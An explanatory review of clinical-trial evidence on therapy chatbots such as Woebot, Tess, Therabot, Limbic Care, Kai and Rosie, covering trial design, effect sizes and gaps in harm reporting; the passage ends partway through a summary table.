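# Therapy Chatbots and General AI Assistants: What Clinical Trials Show About Benefit and Harm

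## What are the two kinds of chatbot, and how is either one tested?

A therapy chatbot is a computer program that offers psychological exercises or emotional support through conversation, usually typed. The idea goes back to 1966, when Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. ELIZA searched the user's sentence for a keyword and built a question around it. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* gives the example of a user who complains about their mother and is asked to say more about her. Commercial products such as Woebot and Wysa followed in the 2010s, and researchers began to test them in clinical trials.

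Since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, many people have taken the same troubles to general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These are all-purpose AI chatbots that their makers did not design as therapy. Does a chatbot designed for therapy relieve symptoms better than a general assistant does, and does it do less harm? A trial can answer the first question without answering the second.

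### One message, three ways of answering it

Suppose a user types that they cannot sleep because they lie awake worrying about the rent.

A rule-based chatbot follows a decision tree, a branching script in which every reply is written in advance. Woebot, the best-known example, used some machine learning, but mainly to sort what users wrote. According to its maker, Woebot Health (2024), classifiers matched the user's description of a problem to categories such as sleep problems and worry about finances. The message about the rent would fall under both. The script would then check the match with the user, perhaps with a stock opening that Woebot Health has published ("It sounds like there's a couple of things here"). If the user said yes, it would begin an exercise on questioning anxious thoughts. Staff writers wrote every line and clinicians reviewed it. This gave the company control over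 the wording, but the script responded only to the category, so a tenant two months in arrears would get the same words as one nervous about next year's increase.

A retrieval-based chatbot compares the user's message and its context with a library of prewritten replies and sends the best match (Tieu, Agyapong-Opoku and Agyapong, 2026, *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*). For the sleepless tenant, that might be a paragraph on racing thoughts at bedtime, which is relevant to the insomnia but doesn't mention the rent. For questions of safety, this design belongs with the rule-based one, because in both a person could check each sentence before any user saw it.

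A generative chatbot writes each reply as it goes instead of choosing from a stock of prewritten ones. A large language model (LLM), a statistical model trained on vast amounts of text, produces the reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, according to what is likely to follow the text so far. If the user mentioned earlier that the rent is due on Friday, the reply might suggest ringing the landlord before then. The same message on another day would probably get a differently worded reply. Unless the developers add a human reviewer, nobody reads the reply before the user does.

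*Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (2025) compared two versions of Woebot in a two-week trial. 
In it, 81 adults used a version with generative elements and 79 used a rule-based version. Users confirmed that the generative version had captured their problem 98% of the time, against 69% for the rule-based one. The study team also read all 2,207 generated replies and found none that broke the trial's preset rules, though they marked four as undesirable. In one case, a user had written only that they felt hungover, and the program replied with a line about "having a good time and creating memories", which a clinician vetting a script would presumably have removed.

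The market has moved towards generative systems. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* reports that the Woebot app ended in 2025 and that Wysa has added generative AI. Some of the trial evidence is therefore about products that no longer exist in the form researchers tested.

### Designed for therapy, or merely used for it

Chatbots can be classified by how they produce replies or by the purpose their makers offer them for. The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) classifies them by purpose, separating chatbots designed and marketed for finding information, getting work done and producing ideas from apps built for mental wellness. Purpose-built therapy chatbots can be rule-based, retrieval-based or generative, while the general assistants are all generative. A trial of the old Woebot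 against ChatGPT would therefore compare chatbots that differ in both their purpose and how they produce replies, and either could explain a difference in harm.

"Purpose-built" is not a regulatory status. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, defines a digital mental health device by its intended use, such as diagnosing or treating a psychiatric condition (*24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee*, 2025). A chatbot whose maker promises only better wellbeing can fall outside that definition. At the committee's November 2025 meeting, the psychologist Vaile Wright said that she knew of no AI chatbot with FDA clearance. Wright's *The Impact of GenAI on Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) set out the product classes for the committee.

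Between a bare general assistant and a fully specialized system lies a range of designs, because developers of generative therapy chatbots usually start from a general model. Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, reviewed 21 studies of such systems, and their examples run from light changes to heavy ones:

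- The developers of HopeBot took GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, and added a prompt, meaning standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's messages. The prompt fixed the order and scoring of a depression questionnaire. The model itself stayed as it was.
- Therabot's developers fine-tuned their models: they trained two openly available LLMs further on expert-curated transcripts of cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), which teaches people to notice and test unhelpful thoughts and to change habits. Fine-tuning alters the model.
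- Limbic Care, which England's National Health Service has used alongside group therapy, places GPT-4 inside a layer of other software that interprets what the user writes and supports the safety of the conversation.

Many teams combine these methods, so "specialized design" can mean anything from a page of instructions to an architecture in which users never interact with the model directly. Torous (2026), in *Digital Mental Health Research Priorities, Revisited for the AI and Large Language Model Era*, asks researchers to report the base model, interface, prompt and safety filters separately, because each can change what a study measures. Researchers who write only "we tested ChatGPT" leave out most of these details.

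### What a randomized trial can show

People tend to look for help when they feel worst, and many feel better a few weeks later whatever they do. A before-and-after comparison makes that recovery look like an effect of the chatbot. In a randomized trial, people are randomly assigned to get the chatbot or not, so the groups start out alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. If the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the difference in what they received is the likely cause.

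What the other group receives therefore matters as much as the chatbot. A waitlist control gets nothing during the trial and the treatment afterwards. An active control gets something else to use, such as a workbook or another chatbot. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* (Im and Woo, 2025) describes a trial of the Chinese chatbot XiaoE that had both an e-book group and a generic-chatbot group. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, used both a waitlist and an active control. They assigned adults to three weeks with ChatMind, a purpose-built generative chatbot; three weeks with ChatGPT; or questionnaires alone. The questionnaire group could use ChatMind after the three weeks, so it was effectively a waitlist control.

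Better results than a waitlist are weak evidence for a chatbot's particular design, because they also reflect the attention, routine and hope that come with joining a program. Torous cites a study in which control groups using curated popular online content did almost as well as people using purpose-built digital programs. Only a comparison with a general assistant can show what a therapy chatbot's specialized design adds, for symptoms or for safety.

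Blinding is the other weakness. In a drug trial, a dummy pill keeps patients from knowing which treatment they have. Participants in a chatbot trial know whether they have been talking to a chatbot, and because they rate their own symptoms, their expectations can affect the results. Blinding can work better when both groups use a chatbot. In the trial of the two Woebot versions, 66% of the generative group guessed their assignment correctly, compared with 34% of the rule-based group. Most people in both groups thought they had the generative version, so the blinding worked fairly well.

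Some participants hardly open the app. An intention-to-treat analysis keeps everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, however much they used it. Excluding people who stopped early could make the groups less comparable, because those who persist through nine sessions may differ from those who give up after one. The choice of analysis can change the result. In the intention-to-treat analysis by Kuta and colleagues, ChatMind did slightly better than ChatGPT on depression, but the order reversed, also by a slight margin, among people who completed the program as planned. Both differences were small enough to be due to chance.

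### A result worked through

Most chatbot trials measure symptoms with two short questionnaires, on which higher scores mean worse symptoms. The PHQ-9 has nine questions about depression over the past two weeks, each scored from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), for a total between 0 and 27. Totals of 5, 10, 15 and 20 mark the start of mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe depression. The GAD-7 works the same way for anxiety, with seven questions and a top score of 21.

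In the trial by Kuta and colleagues, PHQ-9 scores fell by 2.67 points more in the ChatMind group than in the group with questionnaires alone. To compare such a figure with results on other scales, researchers divide it by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely participants' scores spread. Here the spread at the start of the trial was about 5.7 points:

d = 2.67 ÷ 5.7 ≈ 0.47

By convention, an effect size (d) of about 0.2 is small and 0.5 is moderate. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.47 means the average person in the chatbot group did better than roughly 68% of the comparison group. If the groups did not differ, that figure would be 50%.

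A trial of this size cannot estimate the effect precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.11 to 0.84, or about 0.6 to 4.7 points on the PHQ-9. If the trial were repeated many times, intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect 95% of the time. The result is "statistically significant" here, meaning that the interval excludes zero, but the interval includes both an effect too small to notice and a substantial one.

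Kuta and colleagues put the smallest clinically important change on the PHQ-9 at about 3.3 points, citing *Effective dose 50 method as the minimal clinically important difference* (Bauer-Staeb, Kounali and colleagues, 2021). That paper gives 3.7 for the PHQ-9 and 3.3 for the GAD-7, so Kuta and colleagues seem to have swapped the two numbers. The 2.67-point result is below both, so it may be too small to matter to a patient.

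The 3.7-point threshold also calls for some caution. Bauer-Staeb and colleagues used data from 1,122 patients in two depression trials to estimate the change in score at which a patient had an even chance of reporting that they felt better. It depended heavily on the severity of the patient's initial symptoms, ranging from no change at all for people with very mild symptoms to 14 points for those with the most severe. ChatMind's testers were not seeking treatment, and 3.7 points may be too strict for a group with mild symptoms. The threshold also applies to one person's change, so an average below it doesn't rule out large improvements for some participants.

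### What counts as harm

An adverse event is any unwanted occurrence during a trial, whether or not the treatment caused it. A broken ankle counts, and so does a panic attack after a session. An event is serious if it involves death, danger to life, hospital admission or lasting disability. These definitions come from general medicine, and chatbot researchers have been slow to adapt them. Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed 21 studies and found none that defined an adverse event for a generative chatbot.

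Deterioration is a narrower measure than adverse events, and means that a participant's symptoms worsened beyond a threshold set in advance. England's public therapy services, for example, require a change of 6 points on the PHQ-9 before they count a patient as improved, and a trial could apply the same figure to patients who get worse. Researchers can calculate deterioration from questionnaires that every group already fills in, whereas an adverse event is recorded only if somebody asks about it or reports it.

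Dropout is failure to complete the final assessment, while adherence is how much of the assigned treatment a participant used. Someone can stop using the chatbot on the second day and still answer the last questionnaire. In the ChatMind group, 17 of 44 people completed all nine sessions, while 28 completed the follow-up survey. The same paper's participant table lists 29 dropouts in that group, which is inconsistent with 28 completed surveys. Dropout is the greater concern when assessing harm, because a person who gets worse and leaves the trial has no final score.

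Even if everyone answers the questionnaire, an average can hide harm. If 43 of 44 people using a chatbot improve by 3 points on the PHQ-9 and one gets worse by 12, the average still improves by 2.7 points, and a trial that publishes only averages will record a success. The questionnaire can also miss the harm altogether, because it has one question on thoughts of death or self-harm and none on whether the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice or encouraged a delusion. Safety doesn't imply benefit either, since a program that sends every user the same harmless breathing exercise may help hardly anyone. Two chatbots with identical effects on depression could respond quite differently when a user mentions suicide, so researchers have to count harms in both groups as deliberately as they measure symptoms.

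## What did trials of rule-based therapy chatbots find?

Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017), in *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression*, described what they believed was the first randomized trial of a text-only therapy chatbot. They used a social media flyer to recruit 70 students, aged 18 to 28, who said they had symptoms of depression and anxiety. A computer assigned 34 students to use the chatbot, Woebot, for two weeks. The other 36 got a link to an e-book from the US National Institute of Mental Health that explained depression in college students and listed helplines but taught no CBT.

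### Inside a session

Woebot ran in a messaging app and prompted students every day or two. Conversations lasted 90 seconds to ten minutes. Woebot first asked what the student was doing ("What's going on in your world right now?") and then asked about their mood, which they reported with a word or an emoji. If a student reported feeling anxious, Woebot offered help with whatever was causing the anxiety.

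The chatbot then presented a piece of CBT, often about cognitive distortions, or slanted habits of thought. Suppose a student thinks, "I'll fail on Friday and everyone will see I'm stupid." A short video or word game explains one kind of distortion, such as treating a prediction as a fact. The student looks for it in their own sentence, then rewrites the thought without it, perhaps as "I'm two chapters behind and I have three days." The software needs to interpret very little of this, because the student does the rewriting and the next line of the script can be the same whatever they type.

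Students mostly tapped suggested answers. At certain points they could type freely, and language-processing software selected the next branch of the script. Tess, a rival chatbot from the company X2AI, had a similar stock of prewritten material. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot for Depression* lists Tess's modules, including a 56-message module on cognitive distortions and a 33-message body-scan meditation. After each exercise, Tess asked whether it had helped, then offered more of the same type to users who said yes and something different to those who said no.

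Because every line is vetted in advance, a rule-based chatbot can't make up a dangerous suggestion, but it can send a harmless line at the wrong moment. Ten of the Woebot users complained about the limits of the conversation, such as the program mishandling unexpected answers, and four got stuck in loops. Such failures are merely annoying when a student is nervous about an exam, but if a student hinted at suicide in words the software didn't recognize, the chatbot could continue its lesson on cognitive distortions.

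### The Woebot result

After two weeks, the Woebot group averaged 11.1 on the PHQ-9 and the e-book group 13.7, an effect size of 0.44 (intention-to-treat analysis). The gap of about 2.5 points, like ChatMind's, is below the 3.7-point threshold from Bauer-Staeb and colleagues.

Anxiety did not differ between the groups. Students who finished the trial were less anxious at the end in both groups. The e-book may have helped too, or their anxiety may have eased over the two weeks without treatment.

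Some of the numbers are odd. Both groups started with average GAD-7 scores of 18 or 19 out of 21, which is remarkably high for students who had answered a flyer. When Fitzpatrick and colleagues broke down the Woebot group's PHQ-9 scores by question, restlessness or slowed movement had changed by far the most (d = 2.09), while feeling down had barely changed (d = 0.14). One would expect a program that teaches people to question gloomy thoughts to affect mood more than movement.

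Dropout was 31% in the e-book group and 9% in the Woebot group. (Those percentages come to 14 people, although the paper's total is 12.) To keep everyone in the analysis, the researchers estimated the missing scores from the data they had. This works only if the students who dropped out were doing about as well as similar students who stayed. In a trial of 70 people, a dozen estimated scores can change the results considerably.

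The paper has little on harm and gives no count of adverse events or of students who got worse. Students who mentioned suicidal thoughts, self-harm or long-standing depression automatically got helpline numbers, and a psychologist monitored the service, though not in real time. Scores on the PHQ-9's question about suicidal thoughts fell somewhat in the Woebot group (d = 0.30), but the paper gives no comparable figure for the e-book group.

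### Tess repeats the experiment

Fulmer, Joerin and colleagues (2018), in *Using Psychological Artificial Intelligence (Tess) to Relieve Symptoms of Depression and Anxiety*, ran much the same trial with Tess. They recruited 75 students from 15 American universities. Of these, 24 used Tess for two weeks with daily prompts, and 26 used it for four weeks with less frequent prompts. The control group got the same e-book as in the Woebot trial. Only one student dropped out, from the control group.

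The group that used Tess for two weeks ended the trial less depressed than the control group, but the group that used it for four weeks did not differ significantly from the controls in depression. Both Tess groups were less anxious than the controls.

These results are weaker than they look. The control group was more anxious from the start, with an average GAD-7 score of 9.5 against 6.7 in the two-week group. The paper names a method that can adjust for such a gap, multivariate analysis of covariance, but abbreviates it as MANOVA, the usual name for a method that doesn't, so it is unclear whether the researchers made the adjustment. The one significant result for depression also compares students at two weeks with controls at four weeks, when the controls filled in their final questionnaires. The paper gives an effect size of 0.68 for depression but introduces it as the product of a power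 calculation, which is normally used to work out how many participants a trial needs, so it is hard to know what the figure measures.

Tess could connect a user in crisis with a human counselor, but the researchers left this feature out to match the Woebot trial. Instead, Tess gave out hotline numbers and encouraged the user to end the chat and seek professional help. The students therefore had less protection than the system could offer, and the paper does not report how many needed it.

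Eight years later, Fulmer, Joerin and colleagues (2026), in *Correction*, deleted a sentence that quoted two of Tess's sympathetic replies. The 2017 paper had attributed the same two replies, word for word, to Woebot. Fulmer's team called the sentence an oversight and said they had deliberately copied the Woebot trial's design to compare the two chatbots.

### Other patients and tougher comparisons

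Later trials included people other than students. Im and Woo describe a six-week trial of Woebot with 192 American women who had recently given birth. Woebot users improved more than women with usual care on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire, but not on the GAD-7 anxiety questionnaire or the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale, which is designed for new mothers. It is hard to put much trust in a benefit that appeared on only one of the two depression questionnaires.

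Wysa has less trial evidence than Woebot. In an early study of 129 Wysa users, those who used the app more improved more, but people who are feeling better may simply be more willing to keep using it. Im and Woo's review includes only one randomized trial of Wysa, in 68 Canadian adults with arthritis or diabetes. After four weeks, the Wysa group had less depression and anxiety than the control group. The review also includes a six-week trial of Somzz, a South Korean app for insomnia, in 98 adults. Somzz greatly improved sleep but made no difference to depression or anxiety.

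*Chatbot-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy in Adolescents With Depression and Anxiety* was a pilot trial that compared Woebot with a waitlist. Both groups continued to get usual care from their own doctors. *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth*, a review, reports that Woebot had a large advantage for depression (d = 0.98), but found no significance test for it.

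The same review covers a more demanding comparison, between four weeks of Woebot and a clinician-led CBT group. Woebot was "noninferior" for depression, which normally means not worse by more than a margin set in advance. The review again found no significance test, which a claim of noninferiority needs. The study also had no untreated group, so the results could have been similar because participants in both groups were recovering anyway.

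In the XiaoE trial, 148 Chinese students used their assigned program for a week, and those with XiaoE did better on depression than those with an e-book or a generic chatbot. The generic-chatbot group also had something to talk to, so this result is better evidence for XiaoE's CBT content than a comparison with the e-book alone would be.

Still, the more reassuring evidence on Woebot comes from a team with no stake in it. In *App-based conversational agents for tinnitus distress and mental health*, Jackson, Yeates and colleagues (2026) at Leeds Trinity University in England studied 105 adults with tinnitus, a persistent ringing or other sound in the ears. The participants, whose average age was 54, spent eight weeks using Woebot, using a tinnitus chatbot called Tinnibot, or on a waitlist.

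| Average change after eight weeks | Woebot | Tinnibot | Waitlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression (PHQ-9) | −2.0 | −3.1 | +0.4 |
| Anxiety (GAD-7) | −1.5 | −2.5 | +0.7 |
| Tinnitus distress (0 to 100) | −7.4 | −13.2 | −0.1 |

Woebot's advantage over the waitlist on depression, about 2.3 points, is close to its advantage over an e-book in the 2017 trial. Jackson and colleagues also conclude that a chatbot designed for tinnitus brings extra benefit to people who have it, which is plausible, but they never compared the two chatbots directly. Their follow-up tests only compared each group with its own starting point. The Tinnibot group also began with higher depression scores, which left more room for improvement. The team did not register the trial in advance or track how much participants used the apps.

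These studies provide little evidence about safety. Im and Woo's review includes ten randomized trials and lists safety as "not reported" for nine of them. The exception is a trial of a generative chatbot. Jackson and colleagues don't report adverse events either. Rule-based chatbots appear safe in the published research largely because the researchers didn't report how many harms occurred.

### Small trials with the makers on board

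Most of these trials were small and brief. The 2017 Woebot trial and the Tess trial did not follow participants after the program ended. In Im and Woo's review, follow-up lasted one month for XiaoE and the Polish chatbot Fido, three months for the text-message program CBT-txt, and four months for Somzz. Depression often returns after it lifts, so a good score at two weeks doesn't show whether a person has recovered.

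In some trials, participants' symptoms were too mild to leave much room for improvement. Students in the Tess trial started with average PHQ-9 scores between 6.7 and 8.2. But in the 2017 Woebot trial, 46% of students scored as moderately severely or severely depressed. Both papers still describe their students as a nonclinical population. A chatbot that is harmless for such a group might still harm people in psychiatric care, whom neither trial set out to recruit.

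The companies were also involved in the research. Alison Darcy, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, founded Woebot's maker. In *National Academies AI and Neuroscience Workshop*, she disclosed that she worked for Woebot Health and held stock options in it. Stanford University collected all the data in that first trial except the usage figures, which offers some protection against bias. X2AI staff co-wrote the Tess trial paper, and the company provided the data collection and analysis. X2AI is also listed as an affiliation in *Artificial Intelligence–Based Chatbot for Anxiety and Depression in University Students* (Klos, Escoredo and colleagues, 2021), an Argentine pilot that again compared Tess with a book about depression.

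Woebot Health advertised 18 trials in its App Store listing, "ranging from rapid learning pilots to full blown clinical RCTs" (randomized controlled trials). A company has little reason to look for harms that nobody requires it to report. Its involvement doesn't make a result false, though, and the tinnitus trial found a similar benefit without company involvement.

### What became of the products

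Racing Welfare (2023), a support service that had offered Woebot since 2020, announced that the app would be unavailable in the UK from April 24, 2023. Two years later, Woebot Health emailed users to say it would retire the app altogether on June 30, 2025, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). Users could download their conversations until that day, and the company promised to anonymize all account data after July 31.

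Darcy blamed the shutdown on the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for marketing authorization. Aguilar (2025), in *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*, a newsletter from the health news outlet STAT, reported that this had been a problem even before Woebot Health tried to add generative AI. The problem then grew worse because the FDA had offered no guidance on how to test products based on LLMs. The company stayed open, with nine people working on something new that would avoid FDA oversight.

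In 2021 the FDA gave Woebot's eight-week program for postpartum depression a "breakthrough device" designation, which can speed up a review but is not permission to sell. The Digital Medicine Society's *Woebot Case Study* states that the FDA had not evaluated, cleared or approved Woebot's apps for adults, adolescents or new mothers. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* suggests that the closure also had a commercial reason, a growing preference for generative systems. Neither explanation involves evidence that Woebot had harmed its users or failed to help them.

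Wysa is still on the market, now with what its maker calls "Generative AI technology in a deterministic framework".

X2AI has gone out of business. Its policy was to keep clinical data for seven years, and the transcripts from the Tess trial no longer exist. Fulmer and colleagues therefore deleted the disputed quotation instead of replacing it. Nobody can now check the 14,238 messages that Tess and its 50 users exchanged during the trial for harmful replies.

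## What have trials of purpose-built generative chatbots found?

Dartmouth College's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes the college's trial of Therabot as the first of any generative therapy chatbot. The researchers had fine-tuned Therabot on CBT dialogues written by experts. Nobody can vet a generative chatbot's replies in advance, so the researchers themselves read its conversations with participants, who included people with depression. The psychiatrist Michael Heinz led the study, which *NEJM AI* published in March 2025.

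### Therabot against a waitlist

Heinz's team advertised on Meta's platforms and enrolled 210 adults who had symptoms of major depression or generalized anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The team randomly assigned 106 of them to Therabot and 104 to a waitlist. The app prompted its users daily for four weeks. They could keep using it for another four weeks without prompts, and then the waitlist group got access.

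The trial selected participants using screening questionnaires, according to its registration, which Veeva's *Chatbot for Depression, Anxiety, and Eating Disorders* reproduces. The Dartmouth announcement describes the participants as people with diagnoses, but a clinician who interviewed them might not always have confirmed the disorder their answers suggested.

If someone tells Therabot that they feel nervous and overwhelmed, it might suggest that they step back and ask why. In MedPath's *First Clinical Trial Shows AI Therapy Bot Effective for Depression and Anxiety*, senior researcher Nicholas Jacobson recalled an earlier version that produced "hmm-hmms" and blamed people's problems on their relationship with their mother. Those responses were roughly as advanced as those of ELIZA, a chatbot from 1966. After that version, the team wrote its own training dialogues.

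After four weeks, PHQ-9 scores had fallen by 6.13 points in the Therabot group and 2.63 in the waitlist group, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025). By week eight, they had fallen by 7.93 and 4.22 points, according to Gallagher's *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit* (2026). Therabot's advantage was therefore 3.5 points at week four and 3.7 at week eight, which just reaches the threshold from Bauer-Staeb and colleagues. Symptoms of anxiety and disordered eating also improved significantly more with Therabot than on the waitlist.

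The university publicized larger-sounding reductions of 51% in depression, 31% in anxiety and 19% in concerns about weight and body image. These figures are changes within the Therabot group, so they include the recovery that people make anyway. If a fall of 7.93 points in the depression score is 51%, the group started at about 15.5 (7.93 ÷ 0.51). A waitlist group that started at the same level would have improved by about 27% without the chatbot.

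On average, Therabot's users spent about six hours with it and sent 260 messages, according to a summary by Dartmouth's Center for Technology and Behavioral Health. They rated their working relationship with the program about as highly as outpatients rate theirs with a therapist. Almost three-quarters were getting no medication or other treatment. Because the trial compared Therabot with a waitlist, it can't show how much of the users' improvement came from the CBT.

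Jacobson likened the results to those of the best outpatient therapy. The trial had no therapist group, so his comparison relies on other studies with other patients. In its summary, the center recommends testing Therabot against an active control and against in-person therapy of similar length.

### The same exercises as a PDF

The makers of Limbic Care compared their chatbot app with a PDF workbook that had the same lessons and exercises, with blank boxes to fill in. They recruited 540 American adults through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. All had a GAD-7 score of at least 7 or a PHQ-9 score of at least 9, and none were in therapy. For six weeks, 322 of them had the app and 218 had the workbook. The researchers paid participants for completing surveys but not for using either product.

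The app turned the exercises into a conversation and offered open-ended chat. It also had "guided sessions", in which the chatbot asked about a particular problem, tried to identify the pattern behind it and suggested a matching exercise.

On average, people opened the app 9.6 times and spent 61 minutes in it, compared with 3.9 times and 16 minutes for the PDF workbook. By the sixth week, the average workbook user was looking at the PDF for about half a minute a week.

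Yet the extra time brought no measurable extra relief. PHQ-9 scores fell by 2.97 points with the app and 2.81 with the workbook. GAD-7 scores fell by 2.70 with the app and 3.46 with the workbook, but the workbook group had started out more anxious. Neither difference was significant after adjustment for starting scores. For the app's advantage on depression, the averages and spreads imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.6 to 1.0 points. An advantage as large as Therabot's over its waitlist is well outside that range.

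The company's researchers drew attention to the guided sessions instead. About 30% of app users completed at least one, and those who did more of them had larger improvements in anxiety. But users chose whether to do the sessions, so this finding has the same weakness as the early study of heavier and lighter Wysa users. The researchers also compared 94 people who had completed a guided session with 90 who had made real use of the workbook. Anxiety and depression improved at similar rates in both groups, and the app group did better only on a scale of everyday functioning. The researchers still wrote in their summary that users of the personalized features had significantly greater relief from anxiety than workbook users.

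Because both groups had the same material, this trial isolates the effect of delivering CBT through a generative chatbot. It had no untreated group, so it doesn't show that the CBT worked. A fall of about 3 points in six weeks is close to what Therabot's waitlist group had in four weeks without treatment, although those participants may have had more severe symptoms and so more room to improve.

Twelve people in the workbook group found Limbic Care in an app store and used it anyway. The researchers excluded them, so this was not a strict intention-to-treat analysis. Excluding so few people is unlikely to have changed the result much.

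### Group therapy and a waitlist in one trial

Kai is a chatbot that works inside WhatsApp or iMessage and combines structured exercises from CBT, mindfulness and other approaches with open, generated conversation. *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (Shoshani, *JAMA Network Open*, April 2026) reports a trial in which distressed students in Israel spent 12 weeks using Kai, in face-to-face group therapy or on a waitlist. The trial included 995 students, according to ConsultantLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD*.

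Three months later, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health*, described a trial of 977 students with the same three groups over the same 12 weeks. The results are almost the same too, with Kai's advantage over group therapy on the GAD-7 at 2.10 points, compared with 2.17 in the April paper. Data collection for both began in April 2025. The two papers appear to report one trial, or overlapping groups of students, so counting them as independent confirmations would be a mistake.

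The July paper gives these average scores:

| | Start | After 12 weeks | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (GAD-7), Kai | 7.2 | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| Anxiety, group therapy | 7.5 | 8.7 | 8.5 |
| Anxiety, waitlist | 7.5 | 8.7 | 8.8 |
| Depression (PHQ-9), Kai | 7.6 | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| Depression, group therapy | 8.2 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| Depression, waitlist | 7.9 | 8.9 | 8.8 |

Anxiety among Kai's users fell by only 0.9 points. Most of the two-point advantage came from a rise in anxiety in both other groups. In most trials the untreated group improves somewhat, as Therabot's did. Shoshani and colleagues mention Israel's chronic exposure to conflict, and the country's 12-day war with Iran took place in June 2025, during the trial. If the war explains the rise in anxiety, Kai may have protected students from it, which would be a real benefit but different from treating an anxiety disorder.

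Students attended 10 of the 12 group therapy sessions on average, and 91% said the sessions had helped, so it is also strange that group therapy did no better than the waitlist on anxiety. That result makes Kai's advantage over group therapy on anxiety little more informative than its advantage over the waitlist.

Depression is a better test, because group therapy did help with it, beating the waitlist by 1.25 points. Kai beat the waitlist by 1.91 points and group therapy by only 0.65. Because the researchers were checking several outcomes, they used a stricter test of significance, which the difference between Kai and group therapy did not pass. Three months after the program, Kai was still ahead of the waitlist but not significantly ahead of group therapy. Neither treatment affected symptoms of post-traumatic stress.

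The two treatments also differed in dose. Students could message Kai at any time and spent an average of 82 minutes a week doing so, while the therapy groups met once a week at a fixed time. Kai also tailored its content to each student. Shoshani and colleagues acknowledge that convenience and personalization could account for some of the difference, regardless of the quality of the therapy. The paper describes the trial as preregistered, but it gives April 10, 2025 as the start of data collection and May 12 as the registration date.

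The loneliest students wrote roughly 2,500 words a week to Kai, compared with roughly 1,200 for the least lonely. Kai's effect on anxiety was also larger among lonelier students. This is encouraging for people with nobody else to talk to, but it might also be how dependence on a chatbot begins. The July paper cites studies suggesting that a strong attachment to a chatbot can deepen loneliness over time. A 12-week program with a single follow-up is too short to settle whether this happens. The researchers see Kai's best role as "an adjunct or early intervention tool", according to Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*.

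### A year with a chatbot for new mothers

The longest of these trials found no benefit. Norell and colleagues, whose study Gallagher describes, enrolled 400 people from racial and ethnic minority groups across the United States who were pregnant or had a baby under six months old. Half got access to a generative chatbot called Rosie, and the other half joined a club that sent them a children's book every month. After 12 months, the groups differed by 0.10 points on the GAD-7 and 0.23 on the PHQ-9, and the confidence intervals exclude a benefit of much more than one point on either scale. Rosie also made no significant difference to emergency visits, postpartum checkups, contraception or sleep.

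Headlines about this trial could easily mislead, because Rosie's developers did not build it as therapy. *Designing Rosie the Chatbot with and for Pregnant and New Mothers* describes an app with a chatbot that answers questions about maternal and infant health, along with help pages, videos, a discussion forum and daily health tips timed to the baby's birth or due date. By that description, Rosie is a health information service, so its failure to relieve depression is weak evidence about Therabot or Limbic Care.

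Most participants also had very few symptoms to relieve. The median scores at the start were 2 on the GAD-7 and 3 on the PHQ-9, both below the cutoff for mild symptoms, so a person who scored 3 couldn't improve by the 3.5 points seen with Therabot. The book club may also have helped its members, since it gave them something to do with their child and optional contact with the study staff.

In *Rosie en Español, a Chatbot-Delivered Intervention for Spanish-Speaking, US-Based Latina Mothers*, a smaller pilot trial of the Spanish-language version, anxiety and stress fell significantly over three months among mothers who used the chatbot. But mothers in the book club also improved, and the difference between the groups was not significant. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

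Two results from the year-long trial raise the possibility of harm. Among participants who were pregnant when they joined, those with Rosie reported 40% more pregnancy complications at 12 months. The confidence interval for the ratio (1.02 to 1.92) barely excludes 1, which would mean no difference, and the excess did not appear when the researchers analyzed reports from the whole year together. The trial tested so many outcomes that one such result could easily arise by chance. Users might also have learned from Rosie to recognize and report complications that others overlooked.

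Within the Rosie group, people who used the chatbot more had GAD-7 scores about 1.6 points higher. Yesil (2026), in *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress*, points out that anxious mothers may have asked more questions, or that the answers may have increased their worries. Participants also earned 50 cents per question, up to $45, so some of the use may have been for the money. In the Kai trial, by contrast, students who sent more messages improved more. Neither study randomized how much people used the chatbot, so neither association shows cause and effect.

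### From a waitlist to an active control

Put side by side, the trials show smaller benefits for depression when the comparison group had something to do:

| Chatbot | Comparison group | Length | Advantage on the PHQ-9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | Waitlist | 4 weeks | 3.5 points |
| Kai | Waitlist | 12 weeks | 1.9 points |
| Kai | Group therapy | 12 weeks | 0.7 points |
| Limbic Care | PDF workbook | 6 weeks | 0.2 points |
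| Rosie | Children's book club | 12 months | 0.2 points |

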